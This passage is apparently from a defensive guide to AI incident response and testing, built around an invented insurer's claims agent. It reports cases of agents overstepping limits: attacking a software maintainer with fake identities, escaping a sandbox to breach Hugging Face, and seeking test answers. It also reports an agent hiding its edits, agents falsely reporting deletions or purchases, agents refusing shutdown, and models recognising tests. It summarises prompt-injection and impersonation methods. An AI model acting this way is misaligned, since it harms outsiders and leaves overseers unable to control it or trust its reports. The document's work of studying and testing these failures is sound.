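The debrief should start as soon as the last decision is logged, while people still remember why they hesitated. Vykopal and colleagues found that most of the learning happens in the debrief, and that participants consistently wanted more time for it than the schedule allowed. The insurer reserves 45 minutes for its debrief.

Before anyone speaks, each participant writes down the moment when they were least sure what to do, because otherwise the executive is likely to speak first and the others to agree. The recorder then reads out the log, and the group looks for decisions that came late, had no clear owner or were based on a guess. Vykopal and colleagues warn that people can leave with an experience but nothing to act on, so the insurer's group cannot break for lunch until each change it wants has an owner and a date. The head of IT, for instance, might agree to give the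 night engineer written authority by Friday to stop the agent.

### CISA's exercises and playbook

Government and industry jointly ran the best-known AI tabletops in the United States. In June 2024, CISA held the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. The four-hour exercise brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft building in Virginia, according to CISA. OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) took part.

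Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) reported a scenario in which hackers got past a customised AI agent defending an organisation's email system. The exercise had three modules, and the organisers kept some government participants out of part of it. Separating players can force them to share information, one of the things CISA wanted to study.

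CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. Other organisations could also test a draft before finalising it, since people who try to follow it under pressure will find gaps that its writers missed. CISA's description of the series gives objectives and scenarios but no measure of how well the participants responded.

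At least part of the playbook is still in use. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management*, a paper by two officials at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopted its definition of an AI cybersecurity incident as a working definition (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). The paper applied the definition to attacks on AI systems, put malfunctions in a separate category, and proposed new guidance on both. The insurer's missing excess falls outside the playbook's definition because it is a malfunction, not an attack.

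Newer federal guidance covers some failures that don't involve an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which a highly capable agent takes significant actions without instruction, such as unauthorised financial transactions. The agencies advise organisations to agree on severity scores beforehand, build ways to stop an agent quickly, and run drills of detection, response, recovery and reporting. The guidance is mainly for companies that train or evaluate such agents, but it says the practices may also apply to deployers. Forgetting an excess may count as an uninstructed action or just as a mistake, but the advice would help the insurer either way.

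CISA's future role is less clear. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported in November that the White House had left the agency out of its public discussions of the new group. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. A deployer can still use the 2025 playbook, but it may go out of date.

### Using AI to run the exercise

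Because traditional tabletops are expensive, researchers have tried giving some of the work to language models. Hays and White propose "micro-tabletops", short exercises in which a chatbot plays the facilitator for one person or a small team. Anwar and Liu built AgentBnB, a browser version of the card game *Backdoors & Breaches*, in which the player tries to uncover four hidden stages of a cyberattack. On each turn the player chooses a way to investigate, which works if a simulated 20-sided die rolls 11 or higher. AI teammates discuss each move with the player, and an AI tutor offers hints.

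Four graduate students tried AgentBnB for about an hour each. They rated their willingness to use it at 4.25 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.25 for the card game alone. The comparison was biased towards AgentBnB because the question was about one person preparing for a job interview, while the card game is designed for a group with a human facilitator. The students also had no physical cards to try. All four answered all three quiz questions correctly, but the pilot cannot show whether they learned anything because they took no quiz beforehand and there was no control group.

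A game like this may be a cheap way for a new employee to learn the vocabulary of incident response. It cannot show whether the insurer's heads of claims and IT would agree on who stops the agent, because neither is playing. Vykopal and colleagues found AI useful for narrower jobs, such as rewriting a scenario's emails in a character's voice or spotting gaps in its logic, but not for deciding what an exercise should achieve. Fully automated exercises could reach hundreds of people but had no facilitator to notice when a team agreed too quickly.

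### How tabletops go wrong

If participants don't believe the scenario, they make jokes or object that "our system would never allow that", and the group can spend 20 minutes debating whether the fault could happen. The facilitator can prevent much of this by building the scenario from the company's own complaints and reversed payments, and by asking a handler who will not take part to read it first. A plausible scenario can still be difficult. For example, SANS asks whether an organisation has rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week.

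A facilitator can also spoil an exercise by helping the group decide. When the group falls silent, he asks, "Wouldn't you want to call the provider now?", and everyone agrees. This shows in the log, where the important decisions come straight after his remarks. It is better to let the silence last and announce that another hour has passed and another £1,417 has gone.

Senior people often send a deputy or leave after the opening remarks. The group then says "she would probably approve that" and logs decisions that nobody present had the power to make. The insurer's second inject makes one decision-maker unreachable to test whether someone else can act. If the executive who could act is also missing from the room, the exercise cannot test this, and the insurer should postpone it.

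The easiest problem to overlook is that no one has tested the shutdown. When a participant says "we switch it off", the facilitator assumes the agent has stopped, and the group moves on to the press statement. Nobody asks who has the password, how long the command takes, or what happens to payments already on their way to the bank.

A tabletop cannot test what people say about the system. The engineer may be right that the agent finishes its current claim before it stops, but the group's agreement is not evidence that it does. Discussion also cannot show how often the agent would leave out an excess, or whether the previous model would have made the same mistake. The recorder should mark each such statement in the log as untested. At the insurer, "the agent stops when the engineer presses the button" goes into the assumption register as merely asserted, and keeps that status until someone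 presses the button in a drill.

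## Keeping live tests from causing harm

At worst, a tabletop exercise wastes the participants' time. But testing a stop button requires a running agent, which can send messages, move money and open other people's files. If the agent meets an obstacle, it may try to get around it through the systems of people who never agreed to take part. In each of the three cases below, agents caused trouble for outsiders although nobody had told them to.

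### Malicious code in a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers switched off the filters that normally block hacking and gave the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools.

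In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's Mythos 5 model took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer, the person who looks after the code, to accept it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but strangers had to spot and fend off an attack from a government test, and in several cases their vigilance was almost the only safeguard.

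Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. On 28 July, three days after the agents' first unsanctioned action, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for older models, and acknowledges that it was too slow to revisit that judgement. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible by the permitted route, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

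AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported. By 1 October it could resume most testing, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

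A simpler safeguard would be to tell the agents in writing to leave outsiders alone, which AISI had not done. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested something close to this by replaying the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model carries forward during a long task. Even with 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples. The ban made a large difference, and might work better in the original instructions, but a 12% failure rate is too high to rely on it alone.

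### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model with certain safeguards off. The agents ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and the company's other systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal software store. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, using login details that other organisations had left exposed. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test.

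The sandbox was the main safeguard, and there were too few others. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses how far the company's safeguards covered internal tests. There had also been warnings. In May, agents had used the same software store to exchange messages with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage.

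Hugging Face had to investigate a breach of some of its systems without knowing who the attacker was. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind it. Willison notes that OpenAI publicly admitted five days later that the agents were its own. OpenAI has since said it plans to tighten network and access limits, test the security of its research systems regularly, monitor the agents' written reasoning, and handle incidents through a central process.

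### A missing web page

The third case did not involve a hacking task. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) study how agents respond to ordinary errors. In a trial run, they asked an agent built on GPT-5.2 to fetch a text file from a researcher's website. The file did not exist, and the test software returned a simulated "page not found" message.

The agent kept looking, found the researcher's public code repositories, and read every text file in them. One file contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's safeguards flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the billing contact received a report. University administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

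Jha and colleagues simulated the errors in their main study, but the agents could still reach much of the real internet. Of the runs with simulated errors, 65% led to unsafe behaviour. The researchers removed the website from the study and later audited the agents' outgoing connections, finding no unauthorised contact with third parties. They released their test software with outside connections off by default and their own websites as the targets.

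Most deployers are closer to this case than to the other two. The invented insurer has no reason to give its claims agent hacking tasks or switch off safeguards, but the agent will run into missing files every day.

### Preparing a live test

Testers should begin by working out how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection it has, the Australian government advises in *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance from November 2026. The guidance is for people who test AI hacking skills, but the advice also suits an insurer. The invented insurer's agent can pay claims, email customers and garages, read the policy database and look up repair prices on the web. Before the engineers withhold 200 payment confirmations from a test copy, they make nine preparations:

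1. Copy every service that the agent can change. The copied payment system records instructions but moves no money. Jha and colleagues did the same with email, giving their agents a tool that only simulated sending it.
2. Invent the data. Removing customers' names from old claims is not enough, because a form may still contain a garage's address, and an agent that cannot find an invoice may write to the garage. Every address and telephone number in the test data should lead back to the insurer.
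3. Block all outside connections, then allow the few that the test needs. Before the agent starts, an engineer tries to reach an outside website from inside the copy. If she succeeds, the test does not begin.
4. Cap spending by a means that the agent cannot alter. If a later test needs a real bank, the account behind it holds £100 and has no overdraft, so an agent that repeats a £1 payment all night can lose no more than £100. The model provider's bill needs a cap too, since an agent that retries every ten seconds makes 8,640 attempts a day.
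5. Issue test credentials that work only in the copy and expire the same evening. Engineers also search the copy for real passwords that someone left there by mistake.
6. Get written consent from everyone the test may touch, with dates and limits. The provider or the cloud company could mistake the test for misuse and block the insurer's account, which its real claims also depend on. If the insurer cannot ask a garage for permission, it must make sure the agent cannot reach that garage.
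7. Name one person who can halt the test, and a deputy. She watches the run live, has no stake in finishing it, and tries the stop control before the start.
8. Write down the stop conditions. The insurer stops if the agent tries to reach an address that is not on the list, uses a credential that nobody issued, or does anything the watcher cannot explain within five minutes. A rule like the last one could have halted OpenAI's tests in May, when agents began sending one another messages.
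9. Prepare the notifications. The insurer drafts a first message covering what the agent did, when, and whom to ring, and a lawyer checks beforehand which incidents it must report. Where possible, test traffic carries the insurer's name and telephone number, so that a stranger who notices it does not spend days looking for the source.

Four incidents at Anthropic show why the third item is needed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. One of the incidents happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search of about 141,000 records had missed a set of tests that also had internet access.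 The insurer should therefore keep a list of what each test could reach, because without one it may not know whom to notify.

None of the nine preparations relies on the agent behaving well. The Australian guidance cautions against depending solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards. AISI drew the same lesson from its incident, writing in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

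### When a supplier's test reaches a customer's systems

The insurer may also find itself on the receiving end. Suppose the provider telephones to say that one of its test agents has entered the insurer's claims database. The SANS checklist is a starting point, and the three incidents suggest more specific questions:

- Has the test stopped, who stopped it, and could another copy of the agent still be running?
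- When did the agent first and last touch the insurer's systems? In AISI's test these dates could have been three days apart.
- Which accounts and passwords did it use, and has anyone cancelled them?
- What did it read, change or leave behind? One of AISI's agents left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used.
- Will the provider keep the full record of the run and show it to the insurer? AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read unredacted records while a larger group saw redacted ones.
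- How did the provider search for other cases, and which of its tests did the search leave out?
- What will it change before it resumes testing, and will anyone independent check? AISI and Anthropic both shared records with METR, an outside evaluation organisation.

The insurer should act before it has complete answers. Within the hour, it can cancel the exposed passwords and save its own logs, since the provider's account of what happened may change. It can also use the contract to set a deadline for the first telephone call and name a contact on each side.

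### Realism, and models that recognise tests

A sealed copy protects outsiders but can hide the dependencies that make a real outage serious. Testers using a copy on a spare server, for example, would never discover that the insurer's emergency claims screen shares a cloud with its agent. AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Jha and colleagues used real researchers' profiles because they could not afford to host a copy of the whole internet and did not want to fill public websites with invented people.

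Another drawback of sealing a test is that the model may notice. To find out how often this happens, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight recent models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and what it wrote in its reasoning about the situation.

If a model concludes that its surroundings are fake, it may attack because it expects nobody to get hurt, and the test will then exaggerate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other models in fewer than 10%. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but it might act differently if it believed that real people were involved.

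A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may hold back, so the test understates the danger. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 60%. Anthropic's later models raised it far more often and attempted delivery far less often. Opus 5 attempted it in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models are better behaved or better at spotting a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree on the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

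A model may also be able to work out more than its written reasoning shows. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as a test of conduct. A model can get a clean score for reasons other than restraint. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery either, but it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping, so it might go further where an attack was easier.

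A deployer can estimate how much an agent's suspicion weakens a clean result. Suppose the insurer's agent would obey one in ten hidden instructions during real work, but none when it suspects a test. The insurer sends it 50 forged forms, each with a hidden instruction, and it obeys none of them. If the agent never suspected a test, it would have only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of passing all 50, so the managers could rule out a failure rate that high with some confidence. If it suspected a test on 40 of the forms, only the other ten would be useful evidence, and the chance would rise to 35% (0.9¹⁰). If it suspected a test every time, it would be certain to pass, and the managers would learn nothing about how it behaves during real work.

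A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation matters less when it fails a test than when it passes. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, partly because Mythos 5 said the real maintainer was part of one. Suspicion also matters less when the test measures something other than the model, such as how fast an engineer can cancel the agent's passwords.

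The insurer can regain some realism without exposing anyone to harm. After the agent passes in the sealed copy, it works on a small share of real claims mixed with test forms, while a gate holds every payment and email until a handler releases it. The handler identifies the test forms from a list that is hidden from the agent. Holding a hundred claims a day would add about a sixth to the handlers' usual 600, so the insurer can do this for a week or two but cannot hold all 3,400 claims. If the results are good, it can let the smallest payments through first. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), advises increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence in it grows.

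## Attacking a deployed AI system

The invented insurer's test plan includes only one attack, in which testers send 50 claim forms with hidden instructions to a sealed copy of the claims agent. A single payment made on such an instruction would prove a weakness. If the agent makes none, the insurer still learns something, but less than its managers may think. How much it learns depends on what the testers counted as a success, which routes they tried, how often they tried each, and how skilled they were.

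### Planning the attack

Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024, starts with the damage an attacker could do and works back to the ways of doing it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is more likely to uncover real risks than starting with attack methods. The insurer's testers therefore first write down which harmful results count as a successful attack and where they will look to confirm each one.

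| Harmful result | Where testers confirm it |
|---|---|
| The agent pays a claim that the policy does not cover | The copied payment system's list of instructions, compared with the policy |
| It sends money to an account that the customer did not register | The account number in the payment instruction |
| It pays more than £2,000 without a handler's approval | The payment instruction and the approval log |
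| It gives one customer's data to another | The outgoing messages on the test mail server |
| It marks a claim as settled without paying it | The claims database and the payment list, side by side |

None of these checks relies on the agent's own report of what it did, because that report can be false. The testers also agree on the list before the first attack. Otherwise, after a week without a success, they may be tempted to count a minor result, such as a rude letter, as one. If the agent repeats a hidden instruction but does not follow it, the testers log a near miss and leave it out of the success rate.

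Next the testers decide how much knowledge and access an attacker has. A stranger has only the public claim form. A customer also has the insurer's letters and can see which wording got an earlier claim paid. A garage sends invoices every week, and a former employee may know the agent's written instructions and the names of its tools. Testers save time by starting with the former employee's knowledge. If an attack works, they repeat it with less knowledge to see who else could carry it out. They leave the insurer's filters and payment checks on because they are testing the whole deployment.

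The testers then list every channel through which outsiders' text reaches the agent. The agent reads the claim form, emails, garage invoices, file names, web pages with repair prices, and the name and address fields that customers can edit. Handlers' notes belong on the list because handlers paste customers' emails into them. Anything the agent saves and reads again also belongs there, since text that has no effect at first may take effect later. Pictures need their own tests. Microsoft's team found a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions appeared as text on top of an image.

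Testers can attack these channels in three ways:

- Scripted attacks come from a fixed list, so the insurer can run exactly the same ones after every change to the agent.
- In automated attacks, software rewrites each attempt in many ways and scores the results. Microsoft built a free tool for this, PyRIT, because its people could no longer test so many products by hand.
- Human attackers notice oddities and combine them. In one Microsoft operation, testers got a system to reveal the names of its internal functions, used hidden instructions to make it write a script that ran them, and extracted private user data with the script.

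Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple handwritten attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, which usually require full access to the model.

Testers must repeat each attack because the same model can refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. If a forged form works one time in 20, they need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Software runs these tries and clears the agent's memory after each one so that it doesn't affect the next. The testers keep the memory in a smaller set of runs, since a real fraudster may write to the same agent for weeks.

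### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a two-week experiment from early 2026 in which the researchers set up six agents and invited colleagues to break them in any way they could think of. Twenty AI researchers took part.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messages, files and scheduled tasks. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any command on their machines, some with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and had authority over it. The other researchers could send it messages but had no such authority.

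Shapira and colleagues describe eleven case studies, three of which show different trust gaps. In one, agents obeyed people who were not their owners. Two agents listed, created and moved files for a researcher who gave no good reason for asking. Another researcher complained to a third agent, Ash, about lost emails, accused it of breaching privacy, said that time was running out and asked for a list of every message since the previous day. Ash supplied 124 email records with senders and subject lines, then the text of nine emails. Most of the records and all nine emails were unrelated to the researcher. The agents refused requests that looked suspicious but usually complied with ones that looked harmless, whoever made them.

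Another researcher changed their Discord display name to match Ash's owner's. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash compared the account's permanent ID number with the owner's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation, so it accepted the impostor as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its name and gave the impostor administrative access. An owner who saw only the first exchange would have concluded that Ash could recognise an impostor.

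The remaining gap was between what Ash reported and what it had done. A researcher emailed Ash a fictional password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later told it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion it offered to reset its whole email setup. The researcher agreed, and Ash reported that the secret was gone. But it had wiped only the email program on its own machine, and its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email company's website. Ash could not use its email again until the owner reinstalled the program.

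In the same three failures at the invented insurer, the agent would let a claimant obtain other customers' records, accept a fraudster as the head of claims in a new email thread, and mark a claim as paid when the customer has received nothing. All three cases involved Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, so they do not show that the two Claude agents would have accepted the impostor.

The other eight cases vary widely:

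- An agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email, then forwarded the whole email with the number in it.
- Two agents told to respond to each other's messages kept going for at least nine days.
- About ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed a mail server.
- The model provider's service repeatedly cut off an agent's answers on politically sensitive subjects.
- Ash had published researchers' names without permission. One of them used this to press it into ever larger concessions, until it agreed to leave the server.
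- Two agents helped each other learn to download research papers, which did no harm.
- Ash stored a link to a set of rules that an outsider could edit, and later removed people from the server because the outsider had added them to a list of banned members.
- An impostor got Ash to email a false and defamatory warning to its contacts.

Shapira and colleagues also report five attempts that failed. An agent ignored instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, as well as more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. Agents refused to forge an email's sender or to edit stored emails directly. When a researcher wrote to two agents claiming that someone had stolen their owner's accounts, both dismissed the message as a trick. They were right, but their check was weak, because they asked the supposedly stolen Discord account to confirm that it was genuine. In the fifth attempt,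 one agent warned another that a researcher was probing them both, and the two agreed to be more cautious.

A single successful attack in an exploratory study like this can prove that a weakness exists. One impersonation is enough reason for Ash's owner to change how the agent checks identity, for example by writing the owner's permanent ID into its instructions. But the study cannot show how often impersonation would succeed, because the researchers chose the cases to illustrate different problems and did not record every failed attempt. They also upgraded the agents' software partway through, and the agents carried memories from one attempt to the next.

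Failed attacks on an agent prove even less than successful ones. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them thought of opening a new channel. If the study had ended a few days earlier, impersonation might have appeared on the list of attacks the agents resisted.

### How often attacks succeed

To estimate how often attacks succeed, testers have to count failed attempts as carefully as successful ones, and public competitions do this on a large scale. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes. Participants made every model break its rules in every kind of scenario.

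Participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they typed their attack to the agent directly, and in 27.1% when they planted it in material that the agent read, such as a log or a web page. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The insurer should therefore spend more of its testing time on invoices and photographs than on the chat window.

A second competition tested only planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final message hid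 this from the user.

The second check, on the agent's final message, makes the attack success rates too low for an insurer's purposes. An insurer should count every wrong payment, since the money is gone whether or not the agent's message mentions it. Attacks caused the harmful action in roughly 16% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only about half of those also passed the second check. With the more resistant models, attacks caused the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases.

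The fall from 27.1% to at most 8.5% is not clear evidence of progress, because the first rate is a share of user sessions and the second a share of individual attempts. In the 2026 competition, participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The two competitions also used different models, scenarios and rules about hiding the harm. When a supplier quotes an attack success rate, the insurer should ask whether it is a share of sessions, attempts or submissions.

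Neither rate predicts what would happen at the insurer. Success was easier in the 2026 competition because attackers could see the whole conversation in which they planted their text and knew exactly which action to trigger, and because the organisers had asked providers to switch off extra filters. But each attacker had only one message to work with, while a fraudster can build up a false story over several. Newer models have also replaced some of those tested, including Opus 4.5.

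The comparisons between models are more useful. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. So if the insurer keeps a second provider's model as a fallback, an attack that defeats the first model may well defeat the second. The insurer also can't test its attacks on a cheap model and assume the results apply to a better one.

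Buying a more capable model does not reliably solve the problem either. Among the 13 models, the link between scores on a hard science test and resistance to attack was weak and not statistically significant, although the more capable Claude models resisted better than the smaller ones. Zou and colleagues found much the same a year earlier.

### The AI shopkeeper

In Project Vend, people spent months trying to cheat an agent that ran a real business, whereas contest entrants attack simulated companies for a few weeks. In 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius, based on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic staff. Customers talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. At one point, it also claimed to be a human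 in a blue blazer. After the first phase, Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a stock list that showed what each item had cost. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but this agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. The insurer could face the same problem if it used a second agent to approve the first one's payments.

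Honest customers now got sensible service, but staff could still trick the agent. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, an employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for one option, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The confusion grew until Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected to run the business, and the project's overseers had to step in. In another failure, which a test planner would be unlikely to anticipate, both agents were ready to agree a price in advance for a large quantity of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

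After many months, Anthropic noticed that its staff had largely stopped trying to break the shop, perhaps because the novelty had worn off, so it offered the agent to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Reporters began testing it in mid-November 2025. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), republished by To Vima, reports that Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that staff had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes". In a passage quoted by FlowingData, one journalist told the agent that a company rule, which the journalist had invented, required it to stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. The chief executive agent did not prevent the losses. Both agents accepted a board resolution that staff had forged, and the shop lost more than $1,000 within three weeks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent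 bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*.

The Journal tested the setups from both phases, so some of the losses may reflect problems that Anthropic had already reduced. Even so, the results differed sharply from those in Anthropic's office. When testers who know a system well stop finding problems, they may have run out of ideas or interest.

Andon Labs let about 25 journalists at *Fortune* test a later agent, Vendo, before a conference in June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that one editor forged a letter on hotel notepaper, using the names of senior colleagues, to make a request look official. Vendo rejected it, and also refused to buy firearms. But dozens of simultaneous requests caused Vendo to lose track of several orders and record items as bought when it had not bought them. It ordered everything in a rush the night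 before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

This is the same trust gap as Ash's undeleted email, but here a busy week was enough to cause it without an attacker. One refused letter is also weak evidence that Vendo could resist forgery in general. Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said he did not think humans could do much better at the vending machine business, but acknowledged that the agent gets overwhelmed by many tasks at once.

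A *Fortune* employee also asked Vendo to shut itself down and return control to a human, and it refused. That was a failure only if the employee had the authority to ask. Ash wrongly began a shutdown for an impostor. An insurer needs an agent that stops when the head of claims tells it to but keeps working when a claimant does, so its testers should send the same command in each role.

### What each kind of test can find

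In Microsoft's review, testers found that an AI product for processing videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file and reach parts of the company's internal network. The flaw had nothing to do with the AI model, and players in a chat contest or customers of a shop would have been unlikely to discover it. Engineers fixed it by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network. The insurer's agent also opens files from strangers, so the red team needs someone who knows ordinary software security.

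Bullwinkel and colleagues also had their testers play ordinary users, including people in distress, because a system can do harm when nobody is attacking it. But their review gives no overall success rates, and Microsoft chose which five cases to describe in detail, so an outsider cannot use the review to compare products.

| Kind of test | What it found that the others could not | What it leaves unknown |
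|---|---|---|
| Open exploration (*Agents of Chaos*) | Failures that depend on an agent's memory, its owner and a choice of channels | How often they happen |
| Public competition (Zou and colleagues; Dziemian and colleagues) | Success rates over many attempts, and attacks that work on many models | How one company's agent, filters and staff would cope |
| Expert review of products (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Old software flaws, and chains of weaknesses across a whole system | How products compare |
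| Real business under attack (Project Vend) | Lost money, unforeseen legal trouble, and testers who lose interest | Which change caused an improvement |

A company the size of the insurer can use parts of each approach. It might give ten employees from another office the sealed copy for a week, offer them £200 for every new way they find to cause a wrong payment, and have a security specialist examine the software that opens the files. The testers then turn each discovery into a script and run it hundreds of times to measure how often it works.

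### What 300 failed attacks rule out

Suppose the insurer's testers go beyond the 50 forms in the plan and make 300 independent attempts, and all fail. The agent may still have a weakness. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, there would be about a 5% chance that all 300 would fail (0.99³⁰⁰). A success rate much above 1% would make 300 failures very unlikely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate.

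If *n* attempts all fail, dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer. The 50 forms in the insurer's plan would rule out only rates above about 6%. The testers would need 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%.

A fraudster can try more than once, so even a 1% success rate matters. With 100 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.5%, the rate against the most resistant model in the 2026 competition, it would still be 39%. The true rate at the insurer may be far lower than the 1% bound, or zero, but 300 failed attempts are too few to establish that.

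The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not predict the result of another. Testers often break this assumption without noticing. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 30 different forms, each sent ten times, and each form either always works or never does. The repeats then add no evidence, and the insurer has only 30 independent attempts and a bound of about 10%. In practice repeats do add some evidence, since many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. The 300 attempts therefore count as somewhere between 30 and 300 independent ones.

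Attackers who learn break the assumption in a more dangerous way. A fraudster reads the rejection letter, changes the form and tries again, so the tenth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. Once a form works, the fraudster stops experimenting and reuses it. In the 2026 competition, successes against several models began to climb faster after thousands of attempts, possibly because participants were reusing an approach that had worked. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

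At the insurer, 50 fraudulent payments at the agent's £2,000 limit would use up the £100,000 tolerance for wrong payments. If each form had an independent 1% chance of being paid, a fraudster would need about 5,000 forms to get 50 payments. But if the fraudster reused the first form that worked, and it then worked half the time, they would need about 100 forms to find it and another 98 to get the remaining 49 payments. The total, about 200 forms, equals 6% of the claims the agent settles in a day.

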